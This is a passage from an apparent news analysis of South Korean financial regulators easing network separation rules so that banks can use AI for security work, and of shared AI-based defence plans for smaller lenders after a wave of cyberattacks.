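A bank could avoid part of this dilemma by running a model on its own machines. Banstola and colleagues did so, and no sensitive data left the network. Tsegai and colleagues found that their system worked almost as well with a small model that anyone can download, though they tested it on fewer alerts. So banks can probably get useful help with sorting alerts without opening their networks. They are less likely to get such help with finding flaws, because many of the strongest models are available only over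 the internet. Easing the rule therefore helps most when a bank wants to test selected source code, and least when it would be sending out live customer traffic, which is also riskier.

The FSC's first exemptions roughly followed this logic. They last a year and cover only security work. In May, 49 firms were large enough to apply, and by July ten had permission, according to The Korea Herald's *FSC chief vows swift plan to ease network separation rules*. After the attacks began, the FSC postponed the second round, the Russian technology site iXBT reported. On 6 November the FSC named 13 more firms, including NH NongHyup Bank but not KB Kookmin. The omission is understandable, because KB Kookmin had just failed to protect its employees' mobile system, but it also leaves the bank without tools that could help find the next such weakness.

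A task force is due to propose an AI-based replacement for network separation by the first quarter of 2027. On 1 December the FSC repeated that it would widen the exceptions to the network separation rule and work toward removing it entirely for firms with very strong security, according to 세계일보's *금융위, AI산업에 매년 10조원 이상 지원…금융권 망분리 완화*. Most firms must still follow the rule.

### Help for smaller firms

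The original size limit excluded even large payment companies such as Toss and Kakao Pay. People in the industry objected that Mythos could be used to attack those companies too, 머니투데이 reported. Kakao Pay got into the second round, so the FSC has evidently relaxed the limit. But many of the firms attacked since mid-October are smaller still, and an exemption does little for a company with nobody to run the tools.

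On 14 October the FSC said it was considering a shared AI monitoring system for small and medium-sized firms, according to the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. On 5 November it presented a more definite but slightly different plan. The FSI will offer a "one-stop AI defence service", in which AI agents continually search smaller firms' outward-facing systems for weaknesses. Monitoring, by contrast, is meant to detect attackers exploiting such weaknesses.

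Large firms will also share with the whole sector the addresses, methods and malicious code they detect. A trial is due in December and full operation in the first quarter of 2027. This kind of sharing has already proved useful. iXBT reported that several lenders discovered their September intrusions after the FSC passed on the addresses used against Shinhan, although some attacks continued from new addresses.

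The FSC's twice-yearly security checks will start with firms that have at least 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) in assets and 300 employees, and won't reach smaller firms, which need them most, until 2028 or later. Even then, two checks a year leave plenty of time for an attacker whose AI agent can test a website in half an hour. The FSI's continuous search could help small lenders much more than these checks.

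It would also create a single list of every small lender's weak points. Somebody broke into the FSI's website four days after the FSC presented the plan, so the FSI will need stronger security for that list than it had for the website. The service is probably still worth having, because many of these firms can't realistically do the work themselves.
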